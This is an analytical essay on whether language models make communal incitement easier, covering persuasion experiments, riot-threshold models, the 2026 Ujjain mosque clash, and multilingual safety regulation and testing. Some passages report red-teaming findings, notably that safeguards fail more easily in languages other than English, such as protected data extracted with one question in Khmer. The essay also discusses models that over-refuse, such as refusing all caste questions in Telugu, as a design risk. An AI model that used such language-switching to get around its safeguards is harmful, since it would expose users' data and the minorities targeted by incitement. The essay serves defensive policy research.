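None of the 275 people in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI average. The AI advantage also extended to a small action, donating to charity. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

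The models seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Each group's persuasiveness depended closely on the number of claims it made, whether or not they were true. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of a human typist, their lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

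This matters a great deal for incitement because rumours on neighbourhood messaging groups are normally short. People don't read 37 claims about an incident at a temple before deciding whether to go there, so a model would lose the advantage that the experiments measured. It would still write as persuasively as a coached debating champion, at almost no cost, and presumably more persuasively than many local agitators. But nobody has compared models with local agitators on a task of this kind.

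The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also given a new chance to donate, and their donations showed no lasting effect from either the models or the humans. This fading is less reassuring for riots than for elections, because a riot can happen even if people stay angry for only one evening.

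Tailoring a message to its reader might make it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. One team found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only a small benefit. Neither result concerns messages matched to a village and its grievances.

### Why a crowd is different

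Unlike someone giving 21 pence more to charity, a person deciding whether to join an attack needs to know what others are doing, because a lone attacker is in danger and a man in a crowd of 300 is fairly safe. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of decision by assuming that each person joins once a certain number of others have joined.

Suppose a town has 100 angry people. The first will act alone, the second needs one other person to have started, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first person throws a stone, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the second person in an otherwise identical town needs two others instead of one, the first person throws a stone and nobody follows. The average level of anger is almost exactly the same in both towns, but only the first has a riot.

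An experiment that measures the average change in private opinion cannot distinguish between these towns. A chatbot might make everyone in the second town slightly angrier without affecting the stone-thrower, or it might influence only the one person who mattered. A message would reliably help violence start if it changed what people expect of one another, for example by saying that everyone is going to the crossroads at nine and the police won't come. Such a message depends much more on a believable sender than on good arguments.

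Hackenburg and colleagues note some of these limits. They say the advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts, because the persuaders in their study were strangers to the participants. They also cite earlier work in which conversations dense with information were less effective at moving people to political action. All their participants were adults fluent in English who had volunteered for paid surveys, so the study provides no evidence about persuasion in Sinhala or Amharic, or about its effect on young men outside a shrine.

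### Where the savings would fall

Language models save money on incitement mainly for outsiders, such as a foreign influence operation or a party office far from the district, who would otherwise need translators. A local organiser in Uttar Pradesh who speaks Hindi, and has friends who do, can already get slogans written for free. Outsiders save most in the least-served languages, but models have been weakest in those languages, which is a difficulty for the claim that they make incitement cheaper there. The same models that wrote usable hate speech in Tamil often failed to understand a request in Yoruba or Amharic.

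The difficulty shrinks as models improve, and newer models already handle many more languages competently. Outsiders also cannot easily judge the text they generate. Someone who doesn't read Hausa will not notice that a leaflet sounds like a foreigner wrote it, but its readers will.

For a local organiser, speed may matter more than cost. After a killing, people may be frightened and unsure what happened for only a few hours. A person with a chatbot could write a version of a rumour for each of twenty villages, with the right place names, before the police issue a statement. This advantage is plausible but untested, since the studies of unsafe rates measured whether a model would write the material, not how much time it saved or whether local readers found it convincing.

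### Whether organisers are short of text

Communal organisers seem to have little trouble producing hate speech. The Lowy Institute's *Use of political violence* reports that the monitoring project India Hate Lab counted 1,165 in-person hate speech events against religious minorities in India in 2024, and linked 279 of them to two Hindu nationalist organisations, the Vishwa Hindu Parishad and its youth wing, the Bajrang Dal. The count for 2025 was 1,318, or between three and four a day. Nearly all of these events also went out online, according to Religion Unplugged's *How Hate Speech Became A Governing Strategy In India*. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Hate Speech Events in India* (2026), such rhetoric used to accompany election campaigns and now continues all year.

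If there is already more hateful material than anyone can read, adding to it changes little. Suppose people in a town see 30 inflammatory messages a day, the most their groups and feeds will carry. If the supply rises from 300 to 600, they still see 30. Hackenburg and colleagues make the related point that online messages in general tend to differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are.

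On this view, organisers lack an audience that trusts them and an opportunity. Research on other media supports this view, suggesting that a medium's effect can depend on existing local hostility. Danning cites a study of Nazi Germany in which antisemitic radio increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism and reduced them in places without one. Schutte and colleagues cite work on Myanmar, where access to Facebook seems to have escalated violence only where ethnic tension was already high, and to have reduced conflict overall.

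The third premise therefore holds easily for established organisations, which have members, speakers and channels of their own. Generated text can still be dangerous when these organisations use it, even though they could have written it themselves, because they have an audience ready to act on an extra message. The Koo results changed when the BJP's supporters arrived rather than when the slogans became more eloquent.

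The people who would benefit most from a chatbot's help are those like a teenager with a grudge and forty followers. He may get a fluent call to violence in seconds, but he has few people to send it to. Influencers have large audiences but no organisation to write for them, and they may want to post within minutes of an event. If generated text adds to communal violence at all, it seems most likely to do so through influencers. Studies of how often models give unsafe responses do not account for who is asking.

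### What moderation misses

In 2018, Facebook had two people reviewing material in Sinhala, the language of Sri Lanka's majority, according to Sri Lankan officials quoted in The Jakarta Post. One local organisation had tried to alert the company to misuse of the platform as early as 2009. Facebook (2021) says that by the end of 2018 it had hired dozens more reviewers who spoke Sinhala or Tamil and had started using software to detect hate speech in Sinhala.

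The fourth premise was plainly true of Sri Lanka in March 2018. Conditions may have changed since then, but there are reasons to think it still holds in part. Detection software remains weak in many languages, as the Bengali classifiers described earlier show. Much of the dangerous material also breaks no rule. A reviewer with perfect Hindi and unlimited time would have left up most of the Ram posts on Koo, and would have struggled to judge the claim about police inaction in Sri Lanka unless somebody had already checked it.

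Platforms can't monitor much of the message traffic. The Lowy Institute describes false rumours about Muslims circulating in India on WhatsApp, which encrypts private messages so that the company can't read them in transit.

Generated text could make moderation harder. Platforms can find copies of a post they have already removed, but a user with a chatbot can produce a hundred differently worded versions that such matching would miss. A rumour that spreads widely mostly spreads as copies, though, because people forward what they receive without rewriting it, so rewording helps a sender with many accounts far more than it helps a message that people pass on. Labelling the text as AI-generated probably wouldn't help much, as Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

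### Ujjain, September 2026

The clearest recent case of generated material preceding unrest involved video. On 28 September 2026 a crowd clashed with police at the Shahi Masjid, a historic mosque in the Indian city of Ujjain. The authorities wanted to remove part of the building to widen a road before a Hindu festival in 2028. Hindustan Times' *Protesters clash with police, stones pelted, tear gas fired* (2026) confirms the clash and its cause.

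Police say AI-generated videos helped draw a crowd of thousands before a clash over a mosque in Ujjain. The Free Press Journal's *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Clash*, which relies on reporting by The Indian Express, describes one clip that showed an excavator demolishing the whole mosque. The local police chief called the clip "completely false". The High Court had allowed only a partial removal, and mosque representatives had agreed to do the work themselves. The crowd gathered on Sunday night. When the removal began on Monday morning, some of them protested, people allegedly threw stones at the security forces, and police used tear gas and batons.

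Jagran (2026), a Hindi news outlet, reports police cases over AI-made images and videos, and over posts that compared the mosque to the Babri mosque and urged people to gather. Outlook India's *Ujjain Police Begin Crackdown On Social Media Creators After Shahi Masjid Clashes* (2026) reported on the day of the clashes that police had booked seven people and detained 15. Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026) reported eight cases against more than 30 people by the next evening.

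The case is weaker evidence for the argument than the headlines suggest. The claim about the videos comes from the police, who took part in the clash and had an interest in blaming outsiders. People already had a reason to object, since part of the mosque really was coming down, and nobody knows how many would have come without the videos. The crowd fought the police, not another religious community, so this was not communal violence in the usual sense, although a false video of a mosque's destruction could lead to it.

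Nai Dunia reports that some of the short clips carried the message "the excavator has come, get to the mosque" (in translation). None of the reports attributes this wording to a language model, and it is hard to see why anyone would need one to write it. The false video looked like proof, which is difficult to achieve with text alone. A written claim that the mosque was gone would have prompted people to reply that someone should go and look.

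Nobody has traced the violence in Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Ethiopia or Ujjain to text written by a language model, so none of these cases is a confirmed example of what the four premises predict. The first three came before ChatGPT existed, and the generated material that police have identified in Ujjain is images and video.

That absence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A short rumour in Hindi looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, whereas a fake video often has visible faults. The rumour also loses any link to its author after a few people have copied and forwarded it. Police usually want to know who posted a message and have little reason to ask how that person wrote it. To show that a chatbot was involved, they would need the conversation from the suspect's phone or the company's records, and would have to match it to a message that people in the crowd had read.

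## What developers and governments are required to do

No rule in the European Union, India or Ethiopia appears to require a developer to test, language by language, whether its model will write incitement. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, comes closest, but it leaves the choice of languages to the developer. Laws against incitement mostly apply to the person who publishes a text.

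| | Covers generated text? | Names incitement? | Requires tests in local languages? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' usage policies | Yes | Usually | No | The developer can close accounts |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Yes, for the gravest risks | Rarely | No | Mostly the developer itself |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for the most advanced models | No, though it mentions violent and hateful content | Not expressly | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties |
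| EU Digital Services Act | Once someone posts it | Indirectly, as illegal content | No, but large platforms must consider language | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| India's criminal code and platform rules | Once someone publishes it | Yes, as promoting enmity | No | Prosecution; platforms can lose legal protection |
| Ethiopia's 2020 hate speech law | Once someone publishes it | Yes, as promoting attacks | No | Prison or fines |

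### Developers' own rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers publish usage policies that forbid customers from using their models to promote violence or hatred. These policies allow a company to close the accounts of customers who break them, but don't require it to check whether its models refuse requests for such content in languages such as Hausa.

A safety framework is a developer's public commitment about when it will test a model and when it will delay its release. These frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or a model that escapes human control. Incitement normally falls under everyday content moderation, so a framework would not usually require a delay because of a high rate of unsafe responses in Bengali.

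The industry's most detailed guidance on testing across languages covers only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, not incitement to violence. The Frontier Model Forum, a body that several leading AI companies set up, published this brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, on 7 July 2026. The forum says it chose those risks because existing multilingual tests already concentrate on subjects such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety. That is true of hate speech, but hardly any of those tests measure incitement separately.

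Much of the forum's advice would also apply to incitement. It recommends reporting results separately for each language and type of harm, publishing disagreement between labellers, and checking the judge model in every language before relying on it. Since nobody can fully test 7,000 languages, it proposes three tiers: full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum standard of safety for low-resource ones. It recommends covering more languages when testing attempts to defeat safeguards, because an attacker can pick any language.

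The tiers would need different criteria if they were used for incitement. The forum would choose priority languages partly by number of speakers and available resources, which favours Hindi over Tigrigna. A developer worried about communal violence should give more weight to recent killings and rumours that are now spreading, so it might test a language with seven million speakers before one with seventy million.

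### The European Union

*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) proposed the kind of rule that is missing. The EU would require developers of the most powerful models to report how well each model works in the 24 official EU languages and how easily users can get round its safeguards in any natural language. The paper did not propose a minimum score, because no test had enough authority to support one. The researchers hoped that stricter limits would follow disclosure, as they had for company emissions.

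To show that such reports were feasible, they gave five leading models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of the 24 languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 complied with harmful requests more often in languages with less text online. The other three models showed no significant trend, and none of the five refused harmless requests more often in those languages. The requests covered many kinds of harm and had been translated with Google Translate. The researchers checked the 19 harmful requests that had succeeded in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation.

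The European Commission published the final code of practice in July 2025. The code doesn't require developers to report results by language. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties. The code applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the code would affect only about 5 to 15 companies. Small downloadable models such as Mistral 7B, which readily wrote hateful posts in several of the tests described earlier, are far below the threshold.

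The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Violent, hateful and radicalising content appears only in a longer list of examples for developers to consider. To count as systemic, a risk from that list has to meet three conditions:

- it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models;
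- it has a significant impact on the EU market;
- its effects can spread at scale.

Incitement fits poorly with the first two criteria, that a risk be specific to the most advanced models and that it have a significant impact on the EU market. A weak model can also write a call to riot, and a massacre in Ethiopia might not affect the EU market significantly, even if the perpetrators used a model sold in Europe.

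The harmful manipulation category is more likely to cover incitement. It includes deliberately distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, and its definition mentions exploiting protected characteristics. A campaign that sent tailored rumours about a minority to a whole region might qualify, but a single leaflet for a village probably wouldn't.

Even where the code applies, it only implicitly requires developers to test in local languages. They must test a model in conditions that match its expected use, and must try at least as hard to extract harmful output as a misuser realistically would. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a model with many Hungarian users needs tests in Hungarian. The code does not require developers to publish the results. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the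 risk.

A developer that learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model's involvement led to a death must also report it within 10 days. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to health or property. These reports could eventually provide the missing evidence on whether chatbots' text contributes to communal violence.

The Digital Services Act applies once people post and share the text. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how their services might spread illegal content, taking regional and linguistic differences into account, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Illegal content includes public incitement to violence or hatred on grounds such as race, religion and ethnic origin, which a 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish.

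Legislators wrote the EU's Digital Services Act for services that spread what users post, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot's private reply to one person. Its language duties also cover only the EU's official languages. A platform must disclose how many moderators it has for Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not for Amharic, which has tens of millions.

### India and Ethiopia

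Section 196 of India's criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, makes it a crime to promote enmity between groups on grounds that include religion, race, language and caste, which makes it wider than Article 20(2) of the International Covenant. It applies to anyone who uses words to promote enmity, whether a person or a chatbot drafted them. It is much less clear whether a developer could be liable for what its model wrote.

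Indian rules for online platforms address generated images and audio more than generated text. Amendments in February 2026 added duties to label synthetic material, defined as realistic audio, images and video. These duties would cover a false clip of a mosque's demolition, like the one in Ujjain, but not a text message telling people to gather at the mosque, although the general rules on unlawful content could still apply to the message.

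Testing in India is voluntary, even with the electronics ministry's own test set, which includes communal violence. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 state that under-represented languages need better tests, and the Frontier Model Forum cites them as evidence of this gap in testing. The commitments are a statement of intent, with no penalty for breaking them.

Ethiopia's 2020 law on hate speech and disinformation prohibits speech that deliberately promotes hatred, discrimination or attacks on grounds including ethnicity and religion. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or up to five if an attack follows. Social media companies are supposed to take down such material within 24 hours of being notified. The law predates ChatGPT and has no provision on testing models.

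Ibrahim and colleagues argue that Ethiopia's national AI policy fails to treat online harm as part of AI development, and they recommend linking it to the rules on hate speech. They also want stronger provisions on local languages, measures against misuse, and funding for media literacy and training. In their earlier tests, GPT-4o missed most of the hateful comments in Amharic, Tigrigna and Afaan Oromo, so automated enforcement of the 24-hour rule would let much of the hate speech through.

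### What governments have tested

Governments have tested models in many languages, but for harms other than incitement to violence. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, to look for cultural stereotypes in four models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that the specialists flagged 2,209 responses and that trained labellers accepted 1,335 of these as biased. Another 308 people took part online the following month.

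About 69% of the accepted responses were in regional languages and 31% in English. The published summary doesn't give the number of attempts in each language, so these shares of successful attempts can't be converted into rates of unsafe responses. IMDA acknowledges that participants may simply have been better at finding bias in their own language. Participants were also asked to behave like ordinary users, so the exercise shows what biases a model might express about a caste or a province in ordinary use, but it doesn't test whether the model would write a call to attack one.

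The second challenge, in January 2026, had less to do with incitement. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make simulated chatbot applications reveal protected data. In the most striking case in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract the data from one application in English, but only a single simple question in Khmer. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), the organisers conclude that developers need to adjust and test safeguards in every language in which they offer a product.

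The joint exercise by national safety institutes came closer to measuring violence. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* covers two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The full set of 699 prompts included 251 attempts to defeat safeguards, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, but it had no category for hate speech or incitement.

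People judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. On average, 85% of one model's responses were acceptable and 74% of the other's, and the institutes did not disclose which model was which. Safe but irrelevant responses counted as unacceptable, so the remaining 15% and 26% were not necessarily unsafe. Results in every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of those in English. Attempts to defeat safeguards worked best, particularly outside English.

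The judge model disagreed with people on 19% of responses in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, most often because a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. This is the most useful finding for incitement, because a request for incitement could easily produce the same pattern.

### The cost of a language with few annotators

Machine testing is very cheap. Kanepajs and colleagues spent about $135 on 24,000 responses, or roughly half a cent each, and used a model to label them. Tests for incitement depend on human labelling, which costs far more.

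Suppose a developer tests one model in one language with 300 requests for incitement and 300 similar but harmless requests. Two native speakers each spend three minutes labeling every response, and a third settles the 15% on which they disagree. That takes about 65 hours. Testing twenty languages would take about 1,290 hours and cost about $39,000 at $30 an hour. The times and wages are invented, but even at ten times the cost, the test would not be a serious expense for a company that spends over $100 million on training a model.

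Finding suitable labellers is harder than paying them. A labeller needs to know the language, the local conflict and the definition of incitement, and must be willing to read hundreds of violent texts. Even national institutes were short of reviewers in the joint exercise. Most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, and some labellers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

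The Cantonese test shows that an evaluation can get local facts wrong even when its labellers are fluent. Canada's institute translated the prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong, then judged the responses by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would respect the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada, so the request was harmless there. A similar mistake about incitement would be worse. For example, a Tamil speaker in Toronto might not recognise a street named in a prompt as the place where a mob had killed three people the year before.

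In a small language community, the available labellers may also all come from one side of the conflict. A developer could recruit from both sides and publish how often they disagree, but a labeller whose name leaks could be in danger. Developers can save effort by having judge models label outright refusals, which they do fairly reliably, and sending everything else to people. A shared panel funded by several companies and institutes would also help, if it keeps its prompts private so that they stay out of training data.

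### What open weights change

A company that hosts its model can fix it for all users at once. If researchers find that it writes incitement in Hausa, the company can retrain it, add a guard model or close the accounts responsible. A company that has released the weights can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall the copies people already have, and those people can remove the model's refusals themselves.

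Suppose a model complies with 40% of requests for incitement in Hausa, and a fix cuts this to 5%. If the company hosts every copy, the fix covers all requests. But if 30% of requests go to downloaded copies that nobody updates, the overall rate falls only to 15.5% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%). The actual rate would be higher, because people who want incitement will prefer the old version.

The European Commission's code takes some account of this. Its examples of precautions include withholding the weights at first, and it requires developers to choose safeguards that suit the way they release a model. It also provides for withdrawing or recalling a model when a risk becomes unacceptable, but a recall doesn't remove copies already downloaded to private computers. The sensible precaution is to offer a model as a hosted service first, let native speakers test it, and release the weights afterwards,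 although this achieves little if an equally capable model without refusals is already free to download.

Open weights also have advantages for neglected languages. A university in Addis Ababa can study how a model refuses requests in Amharic, or train it to refuse better, without waiting for a company in California to do so. Much of the research on why refusals are weaker in some languages than in others would have been impossible without access to weights. A ban on open release would make it harder for local researchers to fix these problems, and it would not remove the copies already in circulation.

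### Should the law require tests in each language?

Supporters of compulsory testing can point out that only the developer can test a model before the public uses it. Outside studies usually appear after a successor has replaced the model, and developers publish averages that could hide a failure in one language. The tests are also affordable. Kanepajs and colleagues cite an experiment in which just 900 additional human-written prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, cut the success of attacks on a model by more than half.

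Critics reply that a legal duty may produce paperwork instead of safety, a danger that Kanepajs and colleagues concede. A developer could also avoid penalties for unsafe responses by making its model refuse all questions about caste in Telugu, including those from journalists and teachers. If the duty covered only the languages a company officially supports, the company could shorten its list. One of the two models in the joint exercise officially supported only English but could respond in other languages. A good rule would therefore cover the languages people use with the model and require developers to report the over-refusal rate alongside the rate of unsafe responses.

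### Or concentrate on platforms?

Others would focus on distribution, because organisers of communal violence rarely lack text. A platform can see that forty new accounts are posting about the same temple, which a chatbot answering one user cannot. It can also slow the spread of a rumour whether a person or a model wrote it. Rules on forwarding or fake accounts don't depend on how well a classifier works in Odia.

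If the aim is to prevent the next riot, the case for regulating platforms is stronger than the case for regulating developers. But platforms, like developers, have too few people who can recognise incitement in languages such as Sinhala, and a law on platforms would not by itself train more. Platforms also can't read encrypted messages. A model can refuse to write a message before there is anything to forward, so modest safeguards in the model are still worth having when they hinder legitimate users little.

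### The danger of giving states more power

Civil libertarians fear that governments will use any new power against their critics. In 2022 police in Delhi arrested Mohammed Zubair, a Muslim journalist who co-founded the fact-checking site Alt News, over a four-year-old tweet containing a still from a 1983 film. The allegations included promoting enmity between religious groups. India's Supreme Court released him on bail the following month. In Ethiopia, prosecutors charged the journalist Yayesew Shimelis with disinformation under the 2020 law, which also punishes hate speech, within weeks of its adoption. He had reported that the government had ordered 200,000 graves for Covid-19 victims.

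Government control over what a model refuses would be harder to notice than an arrest. A prosecutor has to name a defendant and persuade a court, whereas a model trained to refuse an official list of subjects just turns down the request. Someone who asks for help describing an army's attack on a village may never learn that a ministry put the subject on the list. Minorities would have the most to lose if officials treated their accounts of past violence as incitement to revenge.

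The reply is that minorities are also the usual victims of incitement, and that leaving the matter to companies has given them worse protection in their own languages. Requiring companies to measure and publish results also gives a government much less power than letting it order models to refuse requests. Legislators could require results for each language but let an independent body define incitement, starting from the Rabat test. They could also let researchers and affected communities inspect the labels.

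That separation is hard to maintain, even when a law requires it. India's only official test for communal violence comes from a ministry, and an independent body may soon lose its independence in a country without independent courts. In such places it would be safer for institutes abroad to run the tests with paid speakers of the language, including people from the diaspora, although they will miss some things a local reader would notice.
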